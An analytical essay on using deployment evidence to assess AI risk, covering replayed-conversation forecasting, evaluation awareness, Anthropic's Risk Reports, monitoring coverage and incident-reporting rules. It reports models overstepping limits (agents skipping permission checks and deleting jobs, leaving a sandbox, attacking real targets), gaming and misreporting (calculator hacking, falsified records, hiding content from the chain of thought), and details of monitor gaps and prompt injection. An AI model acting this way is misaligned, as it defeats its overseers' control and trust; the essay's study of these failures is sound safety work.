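| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Traditional tests were easy to spot mainly because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or users trying out what it could do.

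The difference between simulated and traditional tests is too large to dismiss. But The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* goes too far in claiming that the model doesn't realise it is being tested. A model that suspects a test only when it sees something like homework would do so at similar rates in real and simulated conversations, even if it could tell them apart from other clues.

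GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations in this experiment. Before a real release, a new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that those replies don't sound like its own. The experiment therefore didn't measure evaluation awareness under the conditions in which OpenAI would use the method.

Simulated conversations produced slightly less evaluation awareness than real ones. A reply in the comments on a forum version of Williams and colleagues' work suggests this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and these events may be less common in a simulation. If so, the simulation may also underestimate misbehaviour, which Williams and colleagues say is often caused by unexpected tool failures.

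### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times during a task to read files, run programs or contact other services. To replay such a task exactly, a developer would have to restore everything the agent could see at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be easier, but the model could then cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

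Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this with GPT-5.5, replaying about 120,000 Codex tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change anything on them.

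To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a detector based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same final turn and asked which was real. Without these aids, the detector mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a stricter test than comparing rates of evaluation awareness, because the detector sees both versions side by side. But the simulator was also based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger detector might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 cannot.

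When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the original conversations. GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi suggested that the new model's greater willingness to act might partly explain this, but still considered the result backsliding. A developer can check for such a decline before its own staff start using the model, so the method could also inform decisions about internal deployment.

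The simulated tools are least reliable when the new model acts very differently from the old one, because the original conversation no longer shows what the tools would have returned. Yet assessors most need a realistic test in these cases. For example, OpenAI's long-horizon model spent an hour looking for a way past a barrier where earlier models had given up. Records of the earlier models would have contained little evidence of what the new model's attempts would lead to.

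### Fewer flags for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI presents this as one sign that Astra is better aligned.

The same document also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This is a reason for caution because the graders in the original study relied on the chain of thought to detect misaligned behaviour. If the two models misbehaved equally often, but the graders caught 80% of Sol's cases and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags. Misbehaviour that is visible in an agent's actions is harder to hide, so Astra may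 well have improved, but we can't tell from the number of flags alone.

Using real tasks didn't remove evaluation awareness either. In tasks that had not begun as tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, concluded from its own tests of Astra that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer.

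### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and got free access in exchange for sharing their conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

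Although its data is old, WildChat correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, also report that it reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. An outsider with access to the model could therefore have found this fault without any private conversations.

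WildChat works much less well for agentic behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents than for the others. But they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold for a group of eight behaviours that includes those six. They presumably averaged the errors in different ways, and a few very large errors may account for much of the larger figure.

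Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader that sees only a confident answer has little chance of noticing that the model is concealing uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models with results from both methods, their ranking almost perfectly matched that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or following bad instructions.

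They acknowledge that their OpenAI judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. Another OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it could share that preference. The forecasting study has a similar weakness, since OpenAI's staff used OpenAI's graders on OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to test public data against their own traffic, but no other developer appears to have published such a test, so it is unclear how well the method works for other companies' models and users.

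### Rare harms and new abilities

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A large service could still produce hundreds of replies with such a behaviour each week, and a single one could be serious. None of the 20 behaviours in the study is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks, two of the most common subjects of developers' threat models.

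Researchers are working on ways to estimate rarer events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a form of importance sampling, in which researchers create an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful replies much more often. They sample from that version and then correct for the difference:

P(harm) = average of [1 if reply y is harmful, otherwise 0] × p(y) / q(y)

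Here p(y) is the probability that the real model writes reply y, and q(y) is the probability that the unsafe version does. Suppose one harmful reply has a probability of one in a million from the real model and one in ten from the unsafe version. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would contain about 100 copies of it. Each copy counts as p(y)/q(y), or 1/100,000, of a case, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million. Sampling the real model directly would take a million replies on average to find one copy.

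*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a second model. It uses signals from inside the original model to judge which partly written replies seem most likely to become harmful, and samples more from those.

These techniques help when a common question occasionally gets a harmful reply, but not when the question itself is rare, because researchers have to find a question before they can estimate how the model will answer it. If one user in ten million discovers a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards, that prompt will almost certainly be missing from the replayed conversations. Testers who deliberately try to defeat the safeguards are much more likely to find it.

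Replayed conversations rarely test a model's new abilities, because people wrote the messages to an older model and rarely asked it for things they thought it couldn't do. Replaying more conversations from the same period wouldn't solve this, but testers can try a new ability as soon as the model has it.

Adversarial tests are therefore still necessary, but they have to become harder to recognise as tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use a model to play the user and the surroundings in an alignment test. This model writes several versions of each step, and a copy of the model under test suggests how to make them more realistic. The test then continues with the version that seems most like real use. They found this a better use of extra computing time than running more tests. Unlike replay, the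 method lets testers choose a rare and dangerous situation and still remove some of the clues that it is a test.

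## How published risk assessments have used the evidence

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its own estimate of the overall danger from its models, so readers can check whether evidence from use changes that estimate. Its system cards cover single models, but a Risk Report covers everything the company does, including models that only its staff use. It assesses safeguards as well as abilities.

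Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February and its second, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August. Detailed accounts of the second report include The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the blogger thezvi's long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

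| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts harmfully on its own inside a powerful organisation | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low | Unchanged, according to ai.rud.is |
| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
| Better-resourced groups make new ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Unchanged |

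ai.rud.is gives the unchanged rating for automated research as "low", although Anthropic had published "very low" in February, so the blog has either misreported the rating or missed an increase. The labels are also vague. As thezvi notes, there is no strict definition of where "very low" ends and "low" begins. Readers can see the direction of a change but not its size.

The table omits cyberattacks because they are not one of the four threats. Anthropic's evidence from use is strongest on hacking, where it has investigated hundreds of accounts, but hacking has no rating for that evidence to change. Evidence about hacking can affect the ratings only indirectly, for example when a model's behaviour in a hacking test suggests something about how it would behave elsewhere.

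### Arguing from a clean record

In February, Anthropic relied mainly on tests for its claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. For example, it argued that the model was unreliable on complex tasks and could do little complex reasoning without writing it down. Experience with earlier models helped set Anthropic's prior expectations.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) sets out the argument from experience more fully. It argues that earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide a harmful goal reliably across a huge volume of use, so if one of them had been pursuing such a goal, people would have seen warning signs after its release. Because nobody saw any, the report concludes that Anthropic's training methods, which were broadly similar for Mythos Preview, probably don't tend to produce harmful goals.

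This argument still depends on tests, because they are a large part of how Anthropic knows that the earlier models were poor at concealment. It also assumes that people would probably have noticed a problem.

Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview than it had before, because the new model was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs. It also acknowledged that a model could decide it must not get caught and behave well for many months after release. It thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 or any weaker model, since such a model would probably have revealed itself at some point.

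The way people use a model can also raise the estimated risk. In February, Anthropic wrote that sabotage would be very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything a model did, but highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight. By April, its staff were using Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, and the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions in the threat model. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, yet rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" because the model was more capable and worked more independently.

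In August, Anthropic made a different argument based on the absence of incidents in its section on biological weapons. Some agents run without the biological classifiers, and an attacker might hijack one through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasoned that if this worked well, people would already be doing it on a large scale to use the model for ordinary tasks for free. No significant operation of that kind appears to have succeeded, so the practical barriers are probably high.

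The lack of large prompt injection schemes may show only that they aren't worth the effort, because people who want free access to a model have easier ways to get it. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, used stolen keys. Looking for a common, profitable kind of abuse is still a clever way to judge whether a rare one is possible.

### What the monitors could have seen

How much a clean record inside the company shows depends on how good the company's monitoring is. Anthropic uses Claude models to check its staff's traffic after the fact. Coverage varies greatly, according to the August figures reported by ai.rud.is and thezvi, which apply to most but not all internal users.

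| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Reply only | All |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
| Tool use that might have a significant effect, in common coding software | Prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% |
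| All other traffic | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Even a 0.2% sample can reveal a common problem. If a model misbehaved 10,000 times in that part of the traffic, the sample would contain about 20 cases. The sample is much less useful for detecting a single serious event. If a break-in took 100 requests and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would have an 18% chance of reading at least one of them.

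Reading a request doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. A second stage, which reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, leaves researchers with about 50 sequences of actions to review by hand each week. But in two of the cases Anthropic tested, it also discarded most of the real alarms. Some loss of real alarms is hard to avoid when misbehaviour is rare. thezvi thinks this would be tolerable if the discarded alarms were random, but a problem if they followed a pattern that a model could learn.

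Anthropic also admits that the monitoring system misses some agent activity in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there are simple ways to switch it off. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, but the ones Anthropic already knew about were more severe.

In one incident, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because there is no record.

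### Why the misalignment rating rose

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and The Next Web quotes its wording as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating.

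ai.rud.is thinks the main cause was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, with deliberate internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten runs, models took unauthorised action against real targets. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its report. But its wording is broad enough to include its own three breaches and the attack on Hugging Face, so the British test may have been only part of the reason.

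The Risk Report had to be complete only up to 15 July, and all these disclosures came later. Anthropic's policy allows a report to include later information but doesn't require it to include all of it. The rating therefore depended on when somebody searched the records. The earliest of Anthropic's own breaches had happened in April, but if the company had left out everything after 15 July, it would probably have published "very low" again.

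To see what the incidents changed, it helps to look at how Anthropic divides the risk. As thezvi describes the August method, Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from two unknown kinds: one that would appear in many situations and one that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, it considers the chance that misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent:

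risk = Σ (chance of occurring × expected harm × share not prevented)

The incidents provide some evidence about the first and last terms. They showed that models would attack real systems to complete a task, and that Anthropic had failed to notice its own cases for months. thezvi uses the second finding to dispute Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misaligned model. ai.rud.is adds that the incidents behind the new rating all occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. That may be true of Anthropic's own breaches, but a test run by the British government would not normally appear in Anthropic's internal traffic.

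Anthropic could reasonably say that its main argument still held. The threat model concerns sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, such as corrupting safety research. Attacking the wrong computer during a hacking exercise is quite different, and the model that did so wasn't trying to hide a long-term plan.

The Next Web concludes that Anthropic raised the rating "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". This contrast is misleading, because the new evidence is what made Anthropic less certain. Suppose the annual risk is one in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and one in 100 if it contains a serious mistake. If q is the probability that the argument is sound, the overall risk is:

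q × 0.0001 + (1 − q) × 0.01

With 99% confidence in the argument, this comes to about 0.02%. With 95% confidence, it is about 0.06%, even though the argument is the same. When a rating is very low, most of the risk may come from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong, so a surprise in a related area can be a good reason to raise the rating even if it doesn't refute any particular step.

Anthropic assessed the risk that someone had deliberately made a model misaligned as "low", then left that risk out of the detailed analysis. thezvi argues that the old overall label of "very low" was therefore too low, because the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. This is right if the overall label is meant to include deliberate misalignment. If it covers only accidental misalignment, it could be consistent with the "low" rating, but it would describe a narrower risk than many readers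 would assume.

Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal documents and discussions, and published its comments. The model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also judged one section more reassuring than the full record justified, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called this criticism fair but published the section without addressing it in more detail. A model's review of its own developer is weak evidence that a report is sound, but specific criticisms like these deserve attention because they can be checked.

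Raising the rating was probably the right decision, but the published argument alone doesn't lead to the higher rating, so readers can't tell how much of it comes from the argument and how much from doubts about the argument. If Anthropic had stated how likely it thought a serious error was, readers could follow how later incidents changed that estimate.

### 133 million exchanges without classifiers

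Anthropic first released models protected by its blocking biological classifiers in May 2025. It also pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and judge their answers. Until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any of this traffic. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

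A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic wrote that someone who wanted to make a weapon could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer testing the models.

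Tests of the classifiers couldn't reveal this. Anthropic's case in February relied on testers and bug bounties to find ways past the safeguards, on threat intelligence, and on a search for widely known "jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat the safeguards). All these methods are meant to detect people getting past a safeguard, but the contractors had no safeguard to get past. Anthropic wrote in August that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

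After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human messages from the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from authorised red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

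This is reasonably good evidence that nobody made obvious, sustained use of the gap. Most conversations were short, and Anthropic argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. But the search was weakest among the red-teaming transcripts, where Anthropic thought an attacker might have hidden. The figures imply that 378 flagged transcripts came from red-teaming. If staff chose their 30 from these and one was malicious, they had an 8% chance of reading it. They could have read the other 348 fairly quickly.

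The search is also weak evidence about how dangerous the gap was. If one contractor in a million wanted to build a weapon, there would be a 95% chance of finding no such person among 50,000, whether the classifiers were on or off.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low", assuming that its classifiers covered everyone they were supposed to. They did not, so Anthropic later corrected the rating to "low". The correction was appropriate even though Anthropic had found no harm and had since turned the classifiers on for the people they had missed, because the rating described the risk in February, when those people were not covered.

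A small gap in coverage can matter more than a weakness in the safeguard itself. If classifiers stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, 5% get through. If 1% of all attempts then come through a route with no classifiers, the share that gets through rises to just under 6%. If the classifiers instead stop 99.9%, the same gap raises the share from 0.1% to about 1.1%, an elevenfold increase. As classifiers get better, improving them further becomes less useful and checking that they are running everywhere becomes more important.

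The evidence mainly changed an assumption about a safeguard and barely changed the estimate of how many people try to make weapons. It did reduce confidence, because Anthropic said the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues". That doubt remains even though this gap is closed, and it applies to other ratings too. thezvi argues that the correction makes it harder to believe that "very low" was still a plausible rating for misalignment.

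A second failure supports the doubt. In April 2026, Anthropic learned only through an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data.

### When tests no longer measure progress

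The rating for automated research increasingly depends on evidence from use because Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detect improvements in its models. In August, Anthropic relied partly on its own use of Claude, which wrote a large majority of the code added to its main software. The company thought its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast.

Outside reviewers had already questioned the February rating. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public material from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, though that conclusion may still have been correct.

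CoBench, one of the new measures, is a test built from records of use. According to thezvi, it gives a model problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and checks whether the model can find their root causes. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would suggest that a model could fully replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release, scored 62.8%. Mythos Preview did better than Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which should have put it at a disadvantage. Either Mythos 5 is worse at this kind of work or the test can't reliably distinguish between models with such close scores.

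Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the observed pace of AI progress in one of its thresholds. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work. The observed pace is harder to manipulate than a test score, but if Anthropic waits until it is sure that progress has doubled, models produced at that pace will already exist.

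Anthropic's rating for new biological weapons stayed the same between its February and August reports, although an important premise changed. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups. In August, it said its models might significantly help the relevant groups, The Next Web reports. Between the two reports, Anthropic changed the capability threshold from AI that can "significantly help" such groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It concluded that its models had not crossed the new threshold.

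There may be good reasons for both decisions. Access to a few world-class experts could well be the main obstacle, and tighter safeguards can keep the overall risk steady as models improve. Anthropic has restricted biological questions on its strongest public model, although it loosened the safeguards on another. But anyone who compared only the ratings would think little had changed. thezvi accepts that companies will sometimes need to relax their rules, but argues that they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a model is about to exceed the old threshold.

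### What the policies require

Companies seem much readier to respond to evidence from use by changing a safeguard than by revising a rating. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan to update its classifiers regularly with information from monitoring, incidents and bug bounties. More recently, the company has moved toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. According to ai.rud.is, one reason is that Anthropic had seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several only by looking across many requests over time.

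The rules for revising a rating are weaker. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. Each new report must discuss what those deviations meant for the level of risk. These rules covered the missing classifiers well, and Anthropic followed them. But the public rating stayed wrong until Anthropic published a correction in mid-August, about four months after it fixed the problem in April.

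Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. An incident involving an internal model could lead to such a finding. But neither rule would apply if Anthropic discovered that a safeguard on an old model had never been switched on, making the model more dangerous than the company had thought.

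Google DeepMind has promised to update its risk domains and thresholds yearly, but it could keep that promise and still leave a mistaken assumption in place for months. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts is much faster, but pausing an activity does not correct the assessment that allowed it.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are still unusually informative. Both corrections in August came from failures that Anthropic could have described much more vaguely. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

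Under a better rule, Anthropic could list the most important assumptions behind each rating, for example that classifiers run on all traffic from outside the company, and say who checks each assumption and how often. If an assumption turned out to be false, Anthropic could have 30 days to publish a corrected rating, the same limit it already accepts for a newly dangerous internal model.

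## Who can see and check the evidence

Even if a company published every assumption behind its risk ratings, outsiders couldn't check most of them. For example, to confirm that classifiers run on all outside traffic, someone has to examine the traffic records, most of which companies keep private. No company has all the information an assessor would want.

### What each party can see

Several companies may handle a single conversation with a model. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the host, which runs the model on its computers, from the application provider, which builds a product around it. OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT and also develops the model. For other products, different companies fill these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the examples of Duolingo,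 which built a language-learning application on GPT-4, and Microsoft, which hosts a model developed by the French company Mistral.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations in its own products, internal use, test results | Who uses other companies' products, and what happens after a conversation |
| Cloud host | Which customers run which models, and how much | What the customers' users are trying to achieve |
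| Business that builds on the model | Its own users and what they do in its product | The developer's tests, and the same users' activity elsewhere |
| Outside evaluator | The model's answers, and sometimes internal records for a limited time | Most real use |
| Government | Its own tests, confidential reports, police and health records | Routine data on use |
| Public | Published reports and news | The records behind them |

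An assessor would like to follow a case from the request to the harm, but different parties hold the records. In the ransomware case, the developer may have the request for malicious software, a cloud company may have the payment details for the criminals' server, and the police may have the victim's complaint. The victim seldom knows whether the criminals used a model, let alone which one.

### Gaps in developers' own records

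Developers generally see more than anyone else, but they miss a good deal. Under a zero data retention arrangement, a classifier can in principle check each message as it arrives, but nobody can review the conversation later. Anthropic could not have found its three breaches without records of old test runs. An investigator can't follow an account's conversations over several weeks if the company deletes them.

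When people use a model through a reseller, the developer can see their messages but not who sent them. A dozen or more people may appear as one customer with a large volume of requests, as in the orthopoxvirus case.

A business that builds on a model can unintentionally hide its users from the model's developer. For example, a tutoring app with 100,000 users might send all their messages through one account. If one user asks about nerve agents 50 times in a month, the developer receives 50 requests among millions and may be unable to tell that they came from the same person. The app's owner knows who sent each message but may have no staff who would recognise the danger. If the developer bans the account, the other 99,999 users lose access too.

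Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may be unable to observe its use at all. Stein and colleagues point out that access to usage data then depends largely on where people run the model. A cloud host still processes the data when people rent its servers, but private machines are run by many small operators, and it would be difficult to collect data from them on a large scale.

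The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. A capability that a developer monitors and restricts today may therefore be available within about a year on machines that nobody monitors. Researchers can put hidden marks in a model to help trace copies of it, but people can get around these marks, and the marks don't show what someone did with a copy.

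People who want to avoid attention have good reason to use routes that the company can't examine. Suppose a company can examine 90% of its traffic, but half of the serious misuse happens in the other 10%. Even perfect monitoring of that 90% would miss half the cases, while a reader who knew only the 90% figure might expect it to miss a tenth.

### Joining records of use to records of harm

Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect and connect three kinds of data. Integration data describe which businesses have built which models into their products, and in what industries and places. Application data describe what people do with those products. Impact data describe harms, near misses, and broader effects such as changes in employment.

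One of their examples is software that screens job applications. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants from a certain group, and a qualified member of that group applies for ten jobs. If the ten employers use different tools that make independent mistakes at this rate, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it repeats its mistake each time, the chance is 20%. A test before release could reveal the error rate but not which of these situations the applicant would face.

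An assessor could start by asking hosts how many requests each model receives from recruitment companies. If one model handles most of them, the assessor would ask the application providers whether employers let it reject applicants automatically or use it only to sort job applications for a person to read. The assessor would then need rejection rates for similarly qualified applicants in different groups.

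If the same model rejects people across an industry without human review, and one group does noticeably worse, the assessor has good grounds to rate the risk as high. The assessor can also use the data to suggest remedies, such as correcting the model or requiring a person to check its rejections. If employers only use the model to sort applications and people read them all carefully, the same error rate deserves a lower rating.

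Governments already have some ways to collect such data. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI, and Britain's statistics office can legally require businesses to answer its surveys. But surveys are less useful for studying crime than recruitment, because employers can report what software they bought, whereas extortionists won't respond. The police may need to seize a computer before they know which developer to ask for information.

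Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to report refused requests and closed accounts may encourage them to detect less misuse. Regulators should therefore ask how hard each company looked for misuse as well as how much it found.

### What public incident databases count

Until governments collect such data, the best-known public records of harm are incident databases. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, usually with links to news articles, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. Each entry names the organisations alleged to have developed and used the system, and those it allegedly harmed. The OECD's monitor uses software to find events in news articles. It separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have.

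These databases can include only events that somebody noticed, connected with AI and made public. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the recorded events may be those that attracted the most attention, rather than the most likely or most severe. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the breaches, so journalists would probably not have learned of them before Anthropic's announcement. Journalists are also unlikely to report on a user who gradually hands over personal decisions to an assistant.

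Growing press attention can make the database's count rise even when the number of incidents falls. If 1,000 incidents happen in one year and journalists report 5% of them, the database gains 50 entries. If 500 happen the next year, but journalists report 20% because the subject has become popular, it gains 100.

An incident database is still useful for finding out what can go wrong. A developer may recognise a fault in its own product from someone else's accident. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin by monitoring public sources, which costs little, and then consider requiring companies to report major incidents.

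### What companies have to report

The EU, California and New York have all adopted reporting rules for developers of the most capable models.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Serious incidents, including some with no deaths or injuries | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic damage | "Critical safety incidents", with the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's |
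| To whom | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule |
| What the authorities publish | The Code sets no schedule for publishing incident reports | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
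| Status in December 2026 | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are meeting their duties. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the Code covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights.

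Companies that sign the Code also have to look for incidents they might otherwise miss. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that they must monitor the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other businesses a way to report problems. The companies' own reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, which is much closer to what an assessor needs than a count of incidents. They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

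Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi helped lead the working groups behind the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), so their papers are not independent support for its approach.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a much higher threshold. It covers death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which concerns single incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

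Most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026 would probably not qualify. Anthropic's 133 million exchanges without biological classifiers wouldn't, because Anthropic found no resulting harm and no model had deceived it. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known harm on the required scale, so it could count only as deception. OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and falsified some records, but it is debatable whether that meets the definition.

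Under the EU's Code, the same attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code's criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear.

The deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident, which makes the difference between them less important. Anthropic had identified its three breaches by 24 July 2026 and announced them on 30 July. If these rules had applied and Anthropic had told the authorities only that day, it would have met a 15-day deadline but missed one of 72 hours or five days. But the earliest breach dated from April, so the longest delay came before any of these deadlines would have started.

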